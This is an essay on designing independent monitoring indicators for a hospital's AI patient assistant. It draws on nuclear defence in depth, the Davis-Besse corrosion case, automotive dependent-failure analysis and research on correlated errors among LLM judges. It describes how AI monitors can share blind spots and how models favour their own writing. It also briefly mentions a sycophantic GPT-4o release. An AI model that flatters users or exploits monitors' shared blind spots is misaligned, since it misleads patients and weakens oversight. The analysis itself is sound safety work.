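Pharmacists can review a sample of the assistant's answers, which gives the hospital a second way to notice bad medicine advice, besides complaints. How much the review adds depends on what it has in common with the complaints. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), US regulators asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to search their designs for failures that could disable several safeguards at once.

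The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats defence in depth as a basic principle of nuclear safety. The foreword to the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) describes it as multiple levels of protection that correct or compensate for failures, whether of equipment, behaviour or organisation. The IAEA's scheme has five levels, which its advisers first described in 1988, according to Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*:

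1. prevent departures from normal operation
2. detect and control the departures that happen anyway
3. control the accidents that the designers planned for
4. limit the course of severe accidents
5. reduce the harm from any radioactive release, for example by evacuation

Layers of defence, like paired indicators, multiply protection only if they fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands will all fail on the same demand once in a million. If a single cause disables all three once in 1,000 demands, joint failure is about 1,000 times as likely.

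A shared sensor could let one failure disable several layers of a reactor's defence. A reactor has a control system for normal running, a trip system that shuts it down, a system that starts emergency cooling, and displays that operators use when acting by hand. All four need sensors. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* calls it a serious safety concern to make sure that one sensor failure disables no more than one of them.

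### Separation, diversity and independence

Two indicators are separate if they share no equipment, data or staff. They are diverse if they differ in kind, such as in what they measure or how they measure it. They are independent if the probability that one is blind is the same whether or not the other is. A pair can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Suppose two of the group's hospitals each run their own copy of the AI classifier, on their own servers and with their own staff. The two indicators are separate, but both copies will misclassify the same phrases.

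The complaint rate and the nurses' response time are diverse indicators. But if one overnight program calculates both, the hospital loses both at once when that program stops running and leaves last month's figures on the dashboard.

Independence on its own is less common. Suppose a pharmacist reads two random samples of 1,000 conversations from the same log, using the same checklist. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, each sample has a 37% chance of containing none. The draws are independent, so both samples miss the problem with probability 0.37², or about 14%. The two checks stay independent only while chance is the sole reason for missing an error. If the pharmacist hasn't heard of a new drug interaction, reading more samples won't reveal it.

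Preckshot makes a similar distinction for reactors. Duplicate equipment deals adequately with random, unrelated failures. The remaining concern is a failure that strikes all the duplicates. Physical and electrical independence is "the beginning, not the end" of that concern, because separate systems can still share a signal, a design error or a maintenance mistake. Diversity is the defence against shared causes that nobody has identified, but it doesn't replace separation. His method assumes that diverse equipment fails together if it has a known dependence.

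An auditor can check separation and diversity by inspecting the system. Independence depends on how often two indicators miss the same problem, so inspection can make it plausible but can't establish it.

### Six kinds of diversity

Preckshot wrote his method for the NRC in 1994, when reactor protection was moving from analogue circuits to software. He divides diversity into six kinds and ranks the differences within each by their effect. Five of the six kinds translate to indicators as follows.

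| Kind | What differs in a reactor | What it would require of two indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology, such as analogue and digital | They reach their figures by different approaches, such as software labels and human reading |
| Equipment | The manufacturer and the basic design | They run on products that don't contain the same main component |
| Functional | The mechanism, the purpose or the speed of response | One exists for another purpose, such as pharmacy billing, and also reveals the fault |
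| Human | The company, the managers, the designers or the testers | Different people define, build and check them, preferably under different managers |
| Software | The algorithms and logic, then the timing | They calculate by different logic, and not merely in different computer languages |

Product names are a poor guide to any of these. Preckshot notes that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and sell it under their own names. The hospital has the same problem if it uses two classifiers built on one language model.

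Engineers once hoped to gain diversity by building some relay circuits to act when current flows and others to act when it stops. This helped less than they expected, and in software a single instruction that turns "yes" into "no" creates the same nominal difference. The hospital's indicators would differ only in this nominal way if it reported both its complaint rate and the share of conversations without a complaint.

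Human diversity is the hardest kind to assess. Preckshot gives most weight to management, which controls resources and sets the culture in which engineers work. He also warns that a company with no reactor experience may be certain both to differ from the existing supplier and to make basic errors.

No formula combines the six kinds of diversity. Preckshot would readily accept an analogue system as diverse from a digital one. He would probably want two digital systems from one developer on similar equipment to differ in software and also in function or signal. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later collected diversity strategies from nuclear and other industries, and its 2010 report includes a method for scoring a system's diversity. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it shouldn't be the only justification for a design.

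### Signal diversity

The sixth kind, signal diversity, means measuring different quantities, any of which can reveal the same condition if the others fail to. It matters most for the hospital because two indicators could differ in every other way and still both count complaints. Two companies with different staff, software and computers would then report the same misleadingly low number.

Preckshot's example is a boiling water reactor. A sudden rise in pressure collapses some of the steam bubbles in the core. The denser water slows more neutrons, so fission speeds up. A pressure gauge and a neutron detector can therefore both reveal the event, although they respond to different physical effects.

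He ranks this arrangement above measuring two quantities through the same effect, as when differential-pressure sensors measure both pressure and water level. He ranks a second set of similar sensors for the same quantity lowest. The hospital's harmful-advice and late-emergency indicators are like the pressure and water level measurements, because they track different things but both depend on how the classifier labels the text. A second classifier that counts harmful advice would be like the second set of sensors. Pharmacy records of corrected prescriptions would be closer to the neutron detector.

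Signal diversity is especially useful when the accident itself distorts the reading. Preckshot describes events in which accident conditions change how an instrument responds, or an unforeseen sequence changes what it measures. Engineers can't list these events in advance, so he recommends another quantity to fall back on. The assistant would distort the complaint rate in the same way if it wrongly reassured a frightened patient. A record that the patient reached the emergency department that evening doesn't depend on how the patient felt about the conversation.

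For several of the hospital's assumptions, the second quantity comes from outside the conversations. An automatic check can compare the logged-in patient's identity with the name on the displayed record. Clinics can count calls about changing a dose. If those calls fall while patients ask the assistant about doses as often as before, patients may have stopped consulting a clinician.

The second quantity also has to cross its own threshold. Preckshot's analysts work out which backup signal would shut the reactor down if the main one failed, sometimes by simulating the accident. He notes that in milder versions of an event it may be unclear whether the backup signal would reach its threshold.

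The pharmacists' review is also a good backup for detecting a large increase in errors but a very poor one for detecting a small increase. Suppose 200,000 of the million monthly conversations concern medicines and 90 of them contain wrong advice. Pharmacists check a random 1,000 of the 200,000 and raise an alarm if they find at least three errors. In a normal month they expect to find 0.45 errors, so they raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. If errors increase tenfold, they expect to find 4.5 and raise the alarm 83% of the time. If errors only double to 180, which already exceeds the safety case's limit of 100, they expect to find 0.9 and raise the alarm just 6% of the time.

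### Shared causes and failures that spread

Something also has to select the 200,000 conversations about medicines, and at that volume it would probably be the classifier. If it doesn't recognise questions that use a drug's street name, the pharmacists never see the answers to those questions, and their review has the same gap as the classifier however well they do it.

Car engineers look for links like this under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. When a safety argument relies on two elements being independent, they carry out a dependent failure analysis, which searches for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. The standard uses "freedom from interference" for the absence of cascading failures alone, and "independence" for the absence of both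 kinds.

The classifier and the pharmacists are an example of a cascade. The hospital could remove the link by sampling from all one million conversations, but a sample of 1,000 would then contain a fifth as many medicine errors. After a tenfold increase the pharmacists would expect to find 0.9 errors instead of 4.5, and their chance of raising the alarm would drop from 83% to 6%. They would have to read 5,000 conversations to restore the 83% chance.

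ISO 26262 calls the routes by which failures become linked coupling factors. An annex to its 2018 edition groups them into seven classes, here with examples from the hospital:

- **Shared resource:** two indicators run on the same server.
- **Shared information input:** both read the same conversation log.
- **Insufficient environmental immunity:** one network outage stops both. In a car, the cause might be heat or electromagnetic interference.
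- **Systematic coupling:** one team writes both from the same mistaken definition of an emergency.
- **Components of identical type:** both use a copy of the same classifier.
- **Communication:** one indicator waits for a message that the other never sends.
- **Unintended interface:** two programs happen to write to the same database table, and one overwrites the other's figures.

A search limited to shared equipment would miss the mistaken definition, because the two indicators could run in different buildings and still contain it.

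### What regulators and standards ask for

Current NRC guidance keeps Preckshot's central point. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* tells the staff who review digital control systems that diversity "needs to be paired with independence". If an applicant relies on diversity within a digital system, its diverse parts may not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat the safety function. They also may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all, and someone has to check periodically that each part still works. The rule about tools is easy to overlook at the hospital, where one settings page may control the threshold of every indicator.

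The NRC doesn't always require diversity. Under a policy its commissioners approved in 2023, an applicant can instead show that another measure prevents or limits the failure, or that the failure contributes too little to risk to matter. Testing can also be enough, but only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which may be feasible for a simple device but is impossible for a classifier that reads whatever patients type.

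One NRC position comes close to requiring independent indicators. It calls for control-room displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions to be independent of and diverse from the digital system, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative. This separates the operators' information from the automatic system, but it doesn't require two displays to be independent of each other. The position is also guidance for reviewers, and applicants may meet the underlying regulations in other ways. One of those regulations requires diversity in protection systems only "to the extent practical". The NRC is still revising its guidance, and in March 2026 it released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

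UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, so they have to look for warnings before a loss. They also have to consider whether each software update calls for new field indicators. But none of the indicator clauses that Ratiu and colleagues list requires indicators to be independent of each other. A car company could calculate a leading and a lagging indicator from the same faulty log and still comply with the rule on lagging indicators.

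Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends a similar pairing for chemical plants and other major hazard sites. In its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), "dual assurance" means setting a leading and a lagging indicator for each risk control system. The leading indicator shows whether people are operating the control as intended, and the lagging indicator shows whether the control achieves its purpose. HSE says that other enterprises can use the same approach. It also warns that too many organisations rely heavily on failure data.

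At the hospital, one risk control is to have enough nurses on duty at night. The leading indicator could be the share of night shifts with full staffing, and the lagging indicator could be the number of emergencies left unanswered for more than two minutes. If shifts are fully staffed and responses are still late, the control isn't sufficient. If shifts are short-staffed and the log shows no late responses, the nurses may be coping, or the log may be wrong. Dual assurance exposes such mismatches, but it can't if both figures come from a shift report that an overworked nurse has no time to fill in.

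The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015) calls for at least one metric in each of six areas, including staff competence, engineering and culture. It also says that assessors for the competence metric should come from another organisation or a corporate governance department. This makes the assessors independent of the site, but the same outside assessor could still supply several metrics and make the same mistake in each.

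For AI, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety and security chapter agree to monitor their models after release. Its many examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and searches of public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must take these examples into account, but the code sets no minimum number of source types and doesn't require the chosen sources to be independent of one another. It also asks signatories to give model access to external evaluators who are independent of the developer.

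The rules for field indicators discussed here call for variety, such as leading and lagging measures, several subject areas or a range of methods. None of them requires one indicator to keep working when another stops detecting problems. The strictest requirements for independence apply to equipment that shuts down a reactor or controls a car.

### Layers act, indicators inform

That difference exists because a relief valve opens on its own when the pressure rises, while a change in an indicator makes patients safer only if someone acts on it.

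*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes the related argument that a site's fences, sensors and other barriers against intruders are not independent layers, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and need a response to go with them. For example, ten sensors that alert the same guard don't count as ten layers of defence, because none of them brings a response if that guard is asleep.

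The hospital's managers could make monitoring worse by adding a second indicator. Suppose each indicator independently misses 5% of violations. If managers investigate when either one raises an alarm, they miss only 0.25% of violations. If they wait for both, they miss 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which is nearly twice the 5% they would miss by always acting on one indicator's alarms.

When only one of two indicators raises an alarm, the benefit of having the second depends on how often managers investigate. Let q be the probability that each indicator misses a violation, b the probability that both do, and r the share of these lone alarms that managers investigate. Managers then overlook the violation with probability b + 2(q − b)(1 − r). Unless the two indicators always fail together, this is less than q, the probability of a miss with one indicator, only if r is greater than one half. This threshold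 doesn't depend on q or b, so making the indicators more independent increases the potential gain but doesn't reduce the share of lone alarms that managers have to investigate.

People may be reluctant to act on an alarm from only one indicator, because the other indicator's normal reading gives them a reason to ignore it. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its testers were uneasy but the A/B test looked good, and OpenAI trusted the A/B test.

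The one advantage indicators have over protective layers is that they can reveal each other's faults by disagreeing. When two indicators that should move together don't, at least one needs an explanation. For this reason, the IChemE Safety Centre advises companies to read their metrics as a set, and to re-examine the leading ones if they improve greatly while the lagging ones don't. Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor other indicators, which would automate part of this check. Neither method helps when none of the indicators shows a problem.

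Nuclear reviewers accept a human response as a layer of defence only if it meets the conditions Preckshot lists. The failure must not have impaired the information or controls the operator needs. The operator must also have enough information, and enough time to analyse it, decide, act, and notice and correct a mistake. The quality of the information matters too. According to the NRC's current guidance, if only part of an emergency cooling system starts and the display wrongly shows success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

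The hospital would fail the timing condition if its pharmacists reported once a month. After a tenfold rise in errors, the assistant would give about 30 wrong answers a day about medicines, or about 900 before the managers saw the first report.

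## Whether different indicators really fail independently

People who recommend a variety of indicators usually assume that indicators built in different ways will miss violations independently. If so, two indicators that each miss 5% of violations will both miss only 0.25%. Computer scientists tested a similar assumption about computer programs in the 1980s and found that it did not hold.

### Programs written separately

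In N-version programming, several people independently write a program to the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. The vote helps only if the versions make different mistakes, so that the correct ones can outvote the faulty ones. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem's explanation is that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

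AI systems that write software seem to have the same problem. Ghanem cites two preprints from 2026, one of them by Nogueira and colleagues, that repeated the experiment with coding agents and found substantial common-cause failure. He also cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs from nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. This analysis is weaker evidence, because two models can be prone to the same kind of error but make it in different programs.

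### Why separate work produces the same misses

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in theory that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Some of the violations that a hospital wants to detect are also hard for everyone. Almost any reviewer will notice an answer that recommends ten tablets instead of one, but far fewer will notice that a medicine interacts with a herbal remedy the patient mentioned four messages earlier.

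Ghanem writes the theory for a pair in which one party makes errors and the other checks for them, but the same formula works for two indicators. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second indicator miss a violation x. If chance alone decides the outcome once x is fixed, the probability that both miss a violation is

average of m₁ × average of m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two indicators tend to miss the same violations. Anyone who only multiplies the two averages is assuming that the covariance is zero.

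An invented case with two kinds of violation shows how much this can matter.

| Kind of violation | Share of all violations | Each indicator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.8% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.7% |

Each indicator misses 5% of violations overall, and 1.7% are missed by both, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the indicators failed independently. Almost all of the joint misses are hard violations. β would have to be about 0.3 for the beta-factor model to produce the same joint miss rate, even though these two indicators share no component that could break.

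The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that forcing developers to use different methods can in principle do better than independence. For example, a classifier might miss more violations described in slang, while pharmacy records might miss more that involve medicines bought without a prescription. If each indicator misses 41% of the tenth of violations that are hardest for it to detect and 1% of the rest, and the two tenths don't overlap, only 0.09% of violations escape both. Each indicator is as good as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the difference in which violations are hard for each to detect. Using separate teams and servers does not guarantee that difference.

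### Language models as judges

A hospital could check its AI classifier by buying a second one built on a different supplier's language model. Research on models that judge other models gives reason to doubt how much this would add. Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognise and favour their own writing. A classifier built on the assistant's own model may therefore be lenient towards the assistant. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors are growing more correlated as the models become more capable. They argue that this undermines using models to oversee models.

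If that trend holds for the hospital's classifiers, an upgrade could reduce the number of errors each one misses but increase the number they both miss. For example, two classifiers that each missed 5% of errors, with 1% missed by both, might each miss 3% after the upgrade, with 1.2% missed by both.

Agreement between two judges is a poor guide to their independence, so Goel and colleagues measure how often models agree on mistakes, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Two judges that each label 95% of bad answers correctly will agree on 90.5% of those answers if their misses are independent, and on 93.4% if they behave like the indicators in the table. Agreement is about three percentage points higher in the second case, which managers might welcome, but the judges miss the same bad answer nearly seven times as often.

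Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If five judges vote and each independently misses 5% of bad answers, the majority misses about 0.12%. But with the table's mix of easy and hard cases, the majority misses 3.3%, which is not much better than a single judge. If each judge missed 60% of the hard cases, the majority would miss 68% of them, so voting would do worse on those cases than a single judge. The hospital would do better to investigate whenever any of the five judges objects. In the table's example, that rule misses about 0.12% of bad answers, though it also produces more false alarms.

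A change of supplier removes only part of what two models have in common. Ghanem lists six things that they can share:

- training data
- the base model from which each descends
- training procedure and vendor
- surrounding tools and prompts
- method of checking
- the standard they check against

Different vendors typically train on overlapping public data, so their models can learn the same error about a drug. A fixed program that checks every recommended dose against a table of maximum doses works differently, so its misses should correlate less with a language model's, but it catches only the kinds of errors it was written to find. If the hospital's medical guidance is out of date, both classifiers, the dose table and the pharmacists may all miss the same wrong answer because they all rely on that guidance.

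Ghanem points out that human reviewers also lose their independence from a machine if they read its output before forming their own view. The pharmacists' review is therefore a better second indicator if they don't see the classifier's labels first.

For this reason he treats independence as a property of each pair that has to be measured on that pair. His coincident-failure ratio divides a checker's miss rate on one system's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of the wrong doses that pharmacists plant in test conversations and 20% of those the assistant produces. The ratio is then 4, and if the assistant produces 100 wrong doses a month, the classifier misses 20 of them instead of the 5 expected from the planted errors.

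Ghanem's larger claim is that AI systems built from shared material fail together when they write, defend and test software. He presents this as a hypothesis and says nobody has measured it across all three roles. The findings on judges come from model outputs that researchers could mark as right or wrong, not from the monthly indicators of a service in use.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

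Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe. They compare seven alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept a technique's drawbacks, such as lost performance. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, with notable variation between techniques.

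In one example, ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, a single technique that fails 1% of the time is safer than all ten combined.

Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently over one that fails less often. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. If its first indicator misses 5% of violations, adding a second like those in the table would leave 1.7% missed by both. Adding a crude indicator that misses 20% would leave only 1% missed by both, if its misses were independent of the first indicator's.

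Dung and Mai reasoned about which conditions would make which techniques fail, but did not run the techniques to count how often they failed together. They also left monitoring and safety evaluations out of their comparison, so their conclusion about shared weaknesses does not cover field indicators.

### Davis-Besse

It may be unfair to base this criticism only on programs and models that do the same job. But the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio missed a problem for years even though the signs of it came from physically different sources.

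The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. It does little harm at normal concentrations, but can corrode steel quickly if the water leaks and the acid becomes concentrated. At Davis-Besse, 69 nozzles pass through the steel head on top of the reactor vessel. In March 2002, during repairs to a cracked nozzle, workers found that it had tipped sideways. According to NRC (2002), the report of a team that inspected the plant that month, acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of steel beside the nozzle. Only a stainless steel lining about 0.3 inches thick was holding back the coolant, and the designers had not counted on it to do so.

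The team thought the corrosion had been under way for at least four years. The plant's operator, FENOC, agreed in its *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) that it had probably gone unrecognised for several years. The plant's engineers knew that nozzles might crack, but had not expected damage like this to the head.

Two later reviews looked at why nobody had noticed: the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* and *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The table combines their figures with the inspection team's.

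| Sign | Usual state | What staff recorded | Limit or rule | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from unknown sources | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8 in 1998–99, then 0.15 to 0.25 | 1 gallon a minute | Relief valves, then leaking flanges |
| Boric acid on the air coolers | Rarely needed cleaning | 28 cleanings from November 1998 to May 2001 | Clean as air pressure falls towards 1.4 inches of water | Relief valves, then leaking flanges |
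| Clogged filters on the radiation monitors | New filters monthly | New filters every one to three weeks from May 1999, sometimes every day or two | Minimum air flow | Relief valves, then a leaking flange |
| Deposits on the vessel head | White or pale | Rust-brown in 1998, over an inch thick in 2000 | Remove deposits; rust colour suggests corrosion | Old deposits, then leaking flanges |

The flanges in the last column are bolted joints above the head, where the control rod equipment attaches to the nozzles. They had leaked for years, usually without causing corrosion.

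The leak rate was unlikely to reveal the crack. The operator later estimated that the nozzle leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one fortieth of the regulator's limit. *Nuclear Regulation* adds that the measurement was so imprecise that it varied between positive and negative numbers from day to day. In the terms used here, the indicator was blind to the violation. By the same estimate, the nozzle accounts for only about an eighth to a quarter of the rise that remained after the plant fixed the relief valves in 1999, so even an engineer who investigated the rise might have found other leaks first. The NRC inspection team concluded that leak rates alone were not a reasonable way to detect cracked nozzles.

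The coolers and filters did respond, and by mid-1999 both were collecting rust as well as boric acid. In November a laboratory reported that the particles from the filters were iron oxide, so fine that they had probably come from a very small steam leak. The plant had already installed large air filters in the building in August and September because the monitors' filters were clogging so often. It also moved the monitors' sampling points to places where their filters lasted longer. According to the NRC task force, the move also appeared to make the monitors less effective at detecting leaks.

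The monitors' three channels, for iodine, noble gas and particles, shared one control-room alarm, which could not sound again while it was already on. After a filter change, the iodine detector could stay saturated for four to eight hours, during which operators would receive no alarm from the other two channels.

The coolers then needed no cleaning between May 2001 and the shutdown in February 2002, although the damage remained. After the shutdown, workers removed 15 five-gallon buckets of boric acid from the coolers and their ducts. The NRC task force noted that operators gradually reduce the acid in the coolant as the fuel ages, which is consistent with less fouling late in each fuel cycle. A manager who saw only the number of cleanings could have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

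The regulator's indicators gave no warning either. In April 2000 the NRC began to grade plants by colour, using inspection findings and figures that operators reported, including coolant leakage. According to *Nuclear Regulation*, Davis-Besse received only green grades, the best available, until the discovery. Under the new system, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance. Because the leak rate was below its limit, their reports stopped discussing the leakage, boric acid and rust that earlier reports had mentioned.

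### Whether a shared explanation defeated the signs

Staff attributed every sign in the table to a familiar and fairly harmless leak. They were partly right, since a change to the pressure relief valves in October 1998 had released coolant into the building, and the leak rate fell once the plant reversed the change the following May. When the signs persisted, staff blamed the flanges instead.

The several signs were a weak test of that explanation, because a leaking flange and a leaking nozzle both release boric acid. Suppose an engineer gives a leaking nozzle a 2% chance. If raised leakage, fouled coolers and clogged filters are each as likely with one kind of leak as with the other, seeing all three leaves the chance at 2%. The instruments are diverse, but they all detect only that coolant is escaping, and the engineer needs to know where from. Rust is more informative if it is ten times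 as likely with a leaking nozzle as with a leaking flange, because seeing it then raises the chance to 17%. These numbers are invented, but the plant's own procedure did list rust-coloured deposits as an indication of corrosion.

Other evidence counted against the explanation that the flanges were leaking. The NRC team noted that inspectors found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only one in 1998, while the deposits on the head kept growing. Earlier flange leaks also hadn't made it necessary to clean the coolers. Each fact was available, but an engineer had to compare the inspection history with the cooler records to see that the explanation didn't fit. The NRC task force found that the regulator never reviewed the evidence together in this way, and that many of the signs were individually weak evidence about the state of the head.

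The regulator and the plant's quality auditors were both supposed to check the operator, but both took their interpretation from it. The regulator's branch chief asked plant staff about the leakage during his visits and got answers that seemed plausible. Regulators who had overseen the plant said afterwards that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". The auditors praised the cleaning of the head in 2000 after reading a written report about it. They did not look at the head or at the videotapes, which showed a thick layer of deposits still in place.

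Partly because of the same beliefs, the plant also lost its most sensitive indicator, visual inspection of the head. A leak of only 0.001 gallons a minute leaves about 15 pounds of boric acid a year, so staff could have detected a tiny leak by looking at a clean head. But they had to work through 18 small openings and could not properly see or clean the centre. An engineer asked for larger openings in 1994. The plant approved the work but did not fund it until 1998, then postponed it again to meet spending targets. According to the NRC team, the reasons for the delay included the beliefs that nozzle cracks were unlikely at a plant of this age and that dry boric acid was harmless.

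A shared interpretation was therefore a major cause of the missed warnings, but not the only one. The leak-rate limit was too coarse to detect the crack, the relief valves masked it for several months, and cost and the restart schedule kept staff from cleaning the whole head. The evidence also looks clearer in hindsight than it was, because every investigator already knew where the hole was. Evidence from another plant finally led to the discovery. In 2001, inspectors at Oconee in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, and the NRC then asked operators of similar reactors to examine theirs.

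### What partial diversity is worth

A second indicator still helps when its failures are correlated with the first's. In the table of easy and hard violations, one indicator misses 50 violations in 1,000, and a second catches 33 of those 50. An independent second indicator would catch 47 or 48, so the correlated one gives about 70% of that benefit, as long as managers act when either indicator raises an alarm. But an engineer who assumes independence in the safety case will claim that both indicators miss only 2.5 violations in 1,000 instead of 17.

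Different indicators did help staff find an earlier leak at Davis-Besse, in 1992, from a joint in the vent pipe on the reactor head. Boric acid coated the air coolers and clogged the radiation monitors' filters, and staff recognised both as signs of a coolant leak and found the source. Seven years later, signs from the same equipment did not lead staff to search in the right place. The 1992 response was also flawed, because the operator expected negligible corrosion and ran the plant until its next refuelling. According to the NRC task force, a resident inspector recalled that the leak had corroded away more than an inch of metal.

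Investigators rarely write long reports about leaks that staff find early, so published cases probably make diverse indicators look worse than they are. Davis-Besse shows that several physically different signs can fail to prompt the right response, but not how often this happens.

### From programs and reactors to field indicators

The research on software probably applies best to indicators that do nearly the same job. Two classifiers that read the same conversations for the same errors are much like two programs written to one specification, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument is a good reason to expect them to miss the same hard cases. The argument applies less to a classifier and a record of emergency department visits, because an unclear phrase that confuses the classifier has no obvious effect on whether the hospital registers the patient's arrival. Even so, both could miss a patient who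 took a wrong dose and stayed at home.

Classifiers can also miss many individual errors and still raise an alarm when errors increase. Suppose the assistant gives 90 wrong answers a month, two classifiers each catch 70% of them, and managers investigate when either count reaches 126, twice the usual 63. If every kind of error becomes ten times as common, each classifier counts about 630. Both counts trigger an investigation even if the classifiers miss the same 270 errors, so correlated misses do little harm in this case.

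Both indicators could miss a narrower fault. If a new model gives 810 additional wrong answers about one drug interaction, and both classifiers miss 95% of such answers, each count rises by only about 40, to 103. The total number of errors is the same as before, but neither indicator crosses its threshold. Studies that report only how often two judges err together on a mixed set of questions would not distinguish these situations. The hospital would have to test the pair on each kind of violation listed in its safety case.

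At Davis-Besse, the failure came at a later stage, when some of the indicators moved and people explained the movement away. The hospital could make the same mistake if complaints, pharmacists' corrections and emergency visits all rose after it opened the assistant to older patients. Managers might reasonably attribute all three increases to the new users, who take more medicines and fall ill more often, and so overlook a faulty model update in the same month. To tell the two explanations apart, they would need a measure that should change under one but not the other, such as the error rate for patients who were already using the assistant. More diverse indicators wouldn't be enough, because a sicker population would move those too.

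None of the works discussed here measured how often two field indicators of an AI service miss the same violation. Without such data, if each indicator misses 5% of violations, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It would be 0.25% if they failed independently. For two classifiers with overlapping training data, the share is probably well above that. For a classifier paired with pharmacy records, it is unclear whether the share is above or below 0.25%.

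## How to find shared dependence and reduce it

The hospital group's managers can find and reduce the dependence their indicators share, even without a measured rate of joint misses. They trace each indicator to its raw sources, count the assumptions behind each source, remove the sources one at a time on paper, add indicators that depend on something else, and then repeat the check. They start with the four indicators calculated from the AI classifier's labels: harmful advice, late emergencies, the language gap and safety complaints.

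### Tracing sources and removing them

Someone can trace an indicator by taking a figure from last month's dashboard and trying to reproduce it using the original records. Starting from a real figure works better than starting from a system diagram, which may only show how the designers meant the data to flow. At each stage the tracer asks which record the number came from, which program changed it, what definition applied and who could have altered it.

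The earlier table of indicators listed four sources: the conversation log, the nurse call log, the complaint form and the classifier. Suppose tracing reveals three more dependencies. One overnight program calculates all four indicators, one manager controls every threshold from a single settings page, and the classifier judges medicine answers against the hospital's medical guidance.

Before counting anything, the managers should also delete every mark in that table where the indicator can't detect a failure of the assumption. This removes four of the six marks for safety complaints, leaving only those for late nurses and data privacy. No indicator then covers the assumption that patients ask a clinician before changing a dose.

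The other five assumptions all depend on the classifier, the overnight program and the settings page. Four depend on the conversation log, two on the complaint form, two on the medical guidance, and one on the nurse call log.

These counts show where to look first, but not which assumptions have a backup. To find those, the managers take each source in turn, suppose that it gives reassuring readings whatever happens, and list the assumptions left with no working indicator. A crash would be too easy a test, because staff usually notice one. If the complaint form fails this way, data privacy loses its only indicator, but late emergencies still show up in the nurse call log. If the classifier does, the hospital has no working indicator for anything. The same is true of the overnight program and the settings page, which few people would think of as safety equipment.

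### Choosing second indicators

The hospital may not be able to add a second indicator for every assumption at once. Leveson ranks indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to. To decide whether an assumption needs protection, she asks if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, because engineers' estimates of probability are often badly wrong. In one of her examples, engineers assumed the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries would fail once in ten million flight hours, but there were two failures in the first 52,000. The hospital should probably begin with the assumptions about medicine advice, emergencies and dose changes, since those three back one another up.

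A second indicator should differ from the existing one in signal, source and owner. Leveson suggests that an independent organisation may need to do the monitoring, because project managers face conflicting pressures. A hospital department with no stake in the assistant is less independent but costs less.

| Assumption | Added indicator | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine advice is accurate | Errors in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations | Pharmacists reading the conversation log | Chief pharmacist |
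| Emergencies reach a nurse in time | Response time in unannounced drills | Test accounts and a stopwatch | Emergency department |
| No patient sees another's data | Mismatches between the logged-in patient and the record on screen | Patient record system | Information security |
| Spanish is as accurate as English | Differences between answers to the same question in both languages | Test accounts | Interpreting service |
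| Patients ask before changing a dose | Calls to clinics about doses | Clinic phone log | Clinics |
| Patients ask before changing a dose | Prescriptions that run out early or late | Dispensing records | Pharmacy |
| The assistant does not diagnose children | Diagnoses given to staff who pose as parents | Test accounts | Children's ward |

Each owner calculates the figure and sets its threshold separately, so neither the overnight program nor the settings page affects the new indicators. The drills and scripted questions can reveal a fault before it reaches a patient, but only if somebody thought to test for it.

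When the managers repeat the removal exercise, they find that their checks on medicine advice still depend on the conversation log. The classifier and the pharmacists both read it, so both would miss any conversation the log had dropped. The managers fix this with little effort by adding medicine questions with known answers to the scripted set.

They can't fix the medical guidance in the same way, because the people who mark the scripted answers rely on it too.

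| Source removed | Unwatched before | Unwatched after |
|---|---|---|
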